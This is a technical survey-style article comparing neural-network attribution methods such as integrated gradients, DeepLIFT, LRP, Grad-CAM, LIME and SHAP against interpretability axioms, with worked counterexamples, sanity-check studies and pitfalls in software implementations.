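Completeness implies sensitivity(a) if features equal to their baseline values also score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication without this condition, which is needed because a method that always gives the whole change in output to the first feature is complete but violates sensitivity(a) whenever only the second feature differs. IG meets the condition because it multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sensitivity(a) does not imply completeness. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity(a), but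 it gives x₁·x₂ the scores (1, 1) at (1, 1), which sum to 2 instead of 1.

### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires a method to give equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. The usual motivation is that training may produce either of two sets of weights that give the same output for every input, and a person affected by those outputs has no reason to care which. Someone studying the network's internal workings might care a lot, so the axiom suits explanations of decisions better than explanations of mechanisms.

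Sundararajan and colleagues use these two networks:

- Network A: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- Network B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, both return x₁ − 1 − max(0, x₂), or 0 if that is negative. If x₁ is below 1, both return 0, so they agree on every input. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards through a network, gives networks A and B different scores. Its "Rescale" rule runs the network on the input and on the baseline, then replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In network A, the input of the final unit rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1/2. The inner units have ratios of 1, so the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In network B, the unit max(0, x₁ − 1) has a ratio of 2/3 and the final unit has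 a ratio of 1, so the scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

| Method | Scores for A | Scores for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, inputs share all the credit | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constants keep their share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ in how they treat constant terms such as the −1 in network A. One version assigns all the relevance to the inputs, so the scores add up to the output of 1 but depend on the implementation. The other assigns some of the relevance to the constants. Ancona and colleagues prove that on ReLU networks its scores equal gradient times input, so they are the same for both networks but sum to 2 instead of 1.

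Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule. Computing a slope through any intermediate quantity gives the same answer, but they argue that ratios of finite changes lack this property. Their formula, however, covers a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate changes cancel and the rule holds for finite changes too. It fails when a unit combines several inputs, as the final units of A and B do. If the networks had only one input feature, completeness alone would force DeepLIFT to give both the same score.

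The same pair of networks shows that DeepLIFT lacks the dummy property, which Sarpong and Commey say it has. A network that joins A and B and subtracts B's output from A's always outputs 0, so neither feature matters. But DeepLIFT's scores at (3, 1) are (1.5 − 2, −0.5 + 1) = (−0.5, 0.5).

These violations may often be small in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, especially on simple models, but did badly on recurrent networks, whose units multiply each other's outputs. For max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂) at (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives both features a score of 1. These scores sum to 2, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT also violates completeness. IG gives 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1.

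### Eleven methods compared

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey has a matrix of methods and axioms, with a short justification for each entry. The table below is based on that matrix, with changes where a proof or counterexample contradicts an entry. "Yes" means the ideal method always has the property. Other entries name the condition the method needs to have the property.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity(a) | Dummy property | Implementation invariance | Continuity |
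| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient saliency | No | No | Yes | Yes | Smooth models |
| Gradient × input | Special networks | Special networks | Yes | Yes | Smooth models |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes | Yes | Bounded slopes |
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Smooth models |
| DeepLIFT | No products | No products | No | No | Most networks |
| LRP | Some rules | Some rules | Some rules | Some rules | Some rules |
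| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No | Some networks |
| LIME | No | Some sampling | Some sampling | Yes | Fixed components |
| Marginal SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continuous models |
| Conditional SHAP | Yes | Not applicable | No | Yes | Not guaranteed |

**Gradient methods.** The "special networks" for gradient times input are ReLU networks without constant terms, with a baseline of zero. Doubling every input doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input is therefore complete on these networks, although Sarpong and Commey allow completeness only for linear models. IG, DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that equals gradient times input all return the same scores on them.

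The survey lists IG as continuous because the gradient can be integrated, but that condition is not sufficient. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) can also be integrated along lines on either side of x₁ = x₂, yet IG's scores jump there. A model with a continuous gradient prevents this. DeepLIFT's scores can jump at the same place, but only if some unit is exactly at its kink at the baseline, which bias terms usually prevent. SmoothGrad is continuous on any ReLU network but fails sensitivity(a). For x² with an input of 0 and a baseline of 1, the slopes on the two sides of 0 cancel, so the score is zero even though the outputs differ.

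**Guided backpropagation** computes a gradient but discards every negative signal that reaches a ReLU unit during the backward pass. In network A, the signal reaching max(0, x₂) is always negative, so x₂ always scores zero. But when x₁ = 3, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the zero score violates sensitivity(a). The method also violates the dummy property. If a network adds max(0, x₂) in one unit and subtracts it in another, guided backpropagation keeps the positive signal and drops the negative one, so it credits x₂ even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

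**Grad-CAM** uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image the network found various patterns. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. If the class score has flattened out, the slopes are zero, and so is the whole heatmap. Stretching can give credit to a pixel the network ignores if nearby pixels matter. Two equivalent networks can have different late layers, so Grad-CAM can explain them differently.

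**LIME.** Sarpong and Commey mark LIME as satisfying sensitivity(a), while Sundararajan and colleagues say that it offers no guarantee. Whether LIME satisfies it depends on how it samples. If it switches components off by setting them to their baseline values, the regression will pick up a component that changes the output. If it only makes small numerical changes near the input, it may stay in a region where the output is constant and miss that component.

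Whether LIME satisfies the dummy property also depends on the sampling, and not only because of coincidences in the sample. For the earlier text classifier that ignores the second of three words, LIME gives that word a score of about −0.02 even when it uses all eight versions of the text (with cosine distance and σ = 0.25), compared with 0.89 for each of the other words. The error is small, but more samples won't remove it.

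Marginal SHAP satisfies sensitivity(a) when it uses a single baseline. The axiom doesn't apply to conditional SHAP, which has no single baseline. The survey lists TreeSHAP as satisfying the dummy property and implementation invariance, which is correct for the interventional version but wrong for the path-dependent one.

### Do explanations depend on the trained model?

A method could fail several axioms and still give some information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for a more basic fault, which is that an explanation hardly depends on what the network has learned. They noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

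"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests explanation methods in two ways. The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The networks included Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand classes, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. The second test trains a network to memorise shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

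Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the explanations from gradients and Grad-CAM. The explanations from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not change even when every weight was random. On the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

IG and gradient times input fell in between. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the two methods' maps still showed the bird from the original photograph, and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Much of the resemblance comes from multiplying by the input. A black pixel with value 0 scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a digit survives on a black background.

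Other researchers found much the same pattern. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that IG's rank correlation was near zero once the last layer was randomised, and that DeepLIFT also responded to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP maps in which a bird is still visible after several blocks have been randomised, although Sarpong and Commey list one LRP rule as passing.

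*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two main objections to these checks. One is that the similarity index includes a factor that is close to zero when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned pure noise would get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

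The other objection uses the dummy property. Suppose we randomise only the upper layers of a network, and the unchanged lower layers don't respond to a certain pixel. The whole network can't respond to that pixel either, so a method with the dummy property must give it zero both before and after randomisation. A faithful method's explanations must therefore keep some similarity. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest with five different seeds, and explained the results with LRP. Lake surfaces, grass and skin stayed irrelevant in all the explanations.

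Networks with skip connections, which copy signals past some layers, can change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, a network of this kind, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with its original scores, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Guided backpropagation still fails the test, though, because its maps stayed the same even when no trained layer was left. Binder and colleagues report that it predicted the effect of covering parts of an image with blurred patches better than gradients, gradient times input and IG did. So it may find regions that matter to many networks, whether or not they are trained.

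The checks may also be too easy. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so the correct map is known. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the checks on these tasks. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a method, and whether guided backpropagation passes depends partly on the task.

### Testing axioms on generated images

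In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should test axioms by experiment even when a proof exists, because practical implementations can break proofs. They used a trained image classifier to create test cases. Starting from an image of random noise, they adjusted the pixels in one patch until the network recognised a class such as "goldfish". They then adjusted another patch until it triggered a different class but barely changed the goldfish score, whether or not the goldfish patch was present. An explanation of the goldfish score should give this "null" patch no credit.

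They did this for 1,000 images and measured how much credit went to the null patch. They also put two patches for different classes in one image and measured how far the explanations of the two classes overlapped. Zero is the ideal result in both columns:

| Method | Credit to null patch | Overlap between classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 |
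| IG | 0.534 | 0.344 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 |

Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, did best. But when the image contained only one patch, every method except Grad-CAM tended to highlight it for both classes, including the one it did not affect.

IG and gradients did badly here although both provably have the dummy property. This is consistent with the proofs because the network still uses the null patch's pixels. The patch is a null player only in a game with two patches, each either fully present or absent. Suppose a and n are the strengths of the two patches, from 0 to 1, and the output is a + 6·a·n·(1 − n). Adding or removing all of patch n never changes the output. But IG passes through images in which both patches are partly faded in, where n does matter,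 and its scores are 2 for a and −1 for n. Shapley values with the patches as players would be 1 and 0.

The patches weren't perfectly null either, since removing them changed the output by about 7% on average. Still, the experiment shows that someone who uses an IG map to judge which objects matter can be badly wrong. Grad-CAM did far better despite having no guarantee. Its successor, Grad-CAM++, was very sensitive to the choice of layer, assigning the null patch a credit of 0.453 with the last layer and 0.827 with the first.

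### Testing methods on a network built by hand

A trained network may not use the features its designers expect, even if it makes no mistakes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edges, and it reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre. They therefore set all the weights of another network by hand. This network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it identifies the colour that covers the most pixels. Some units respond only to one exact colour, and later layers count these responses. Every coloured pixel counts equally, for its own colour and against the others, and the background doesn't count.

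Zhang and colleagues compared each attribution map with the ground truth and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of credit that went to relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area that received credit. A method needed a score of 0.5 to pass.

- IG passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale up to 255, and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0). Occlusion behaved the same way.
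- LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into patches. It failed with one such program, passed with another, and passed even a stricter threshold of 0.6 with a third.
- Deep SHAP passed when the signs of its scores were ignored. It failed when Zhang and colleagues checked positive and negative credit separately.
- Grad-CAM passed for positive credit, the only kind it gives.

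IG violates no axiom when it fails with a black baseline, but only the other baseline fits the question of which pixels stand out from the background. The right choice was known for this network, and a difference in shade that few people would notice changed the result.

The same set-up casts doubt on tests that remove pixels, including the one that favoured guided backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues added a second mode to the network that produces arbitrary outputs for colours the network was not built to handle, as a trained network can for unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by three popular metrics and by the known truth. The correlation between each metric's ranking and the ranking based on the known truth fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for adding pixels in order of importance, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deleting them, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for sensitivity-n.

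### Where software departs from the proofs

A program that approximates one of these methods can lose a property that the ideal method has.

**Sampling.** Many programs estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the typical error in each score after 100 orders is 0.05, so a result like (0.45, 0.55) is common even though symmetry requires equal scores. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The scores sum to 1 regardless of the sample size, so checking the sum can't detect this error. The same is true of KernelSHAP, which constrains its regression to give the correct total.

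**Approximate value functions.** Marginal SHAP keeps the dummy property when it uses only a sample of background rows, but its scores are then complete relative to the average prediction over that sample, not over all the data. Estimating conditional distributions is more problematic because errors can introduce false dependences between features. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules, so with a single baseline of zeros it fails, as DeepLIFT does, on the network that subtracts B from A.

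Integrated gradients (IG) can violate sensitivity(a) when a program approximates its integral with too few steps. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the exact IG score is 1, but the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use gives 0 with one step, 0.8 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. The violation occurs at one step, where the sum is just gradient times input. Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if the two disagree.

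Checking that the scores sum to the change in output can also miss an error. The function x₁ − x₂ can be written as max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁). At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, its IG scores are (1, −1), and a program returns these for the short form. On the line between those points, x₁ equals x₂, so both units in the longer form are at their kinks, where standard software sets the slope to 0. The program therefore returns (0, 0) for the longer form, however many steps it takes. Both pairs sum to 0, the correct change in output, so both pass the check.
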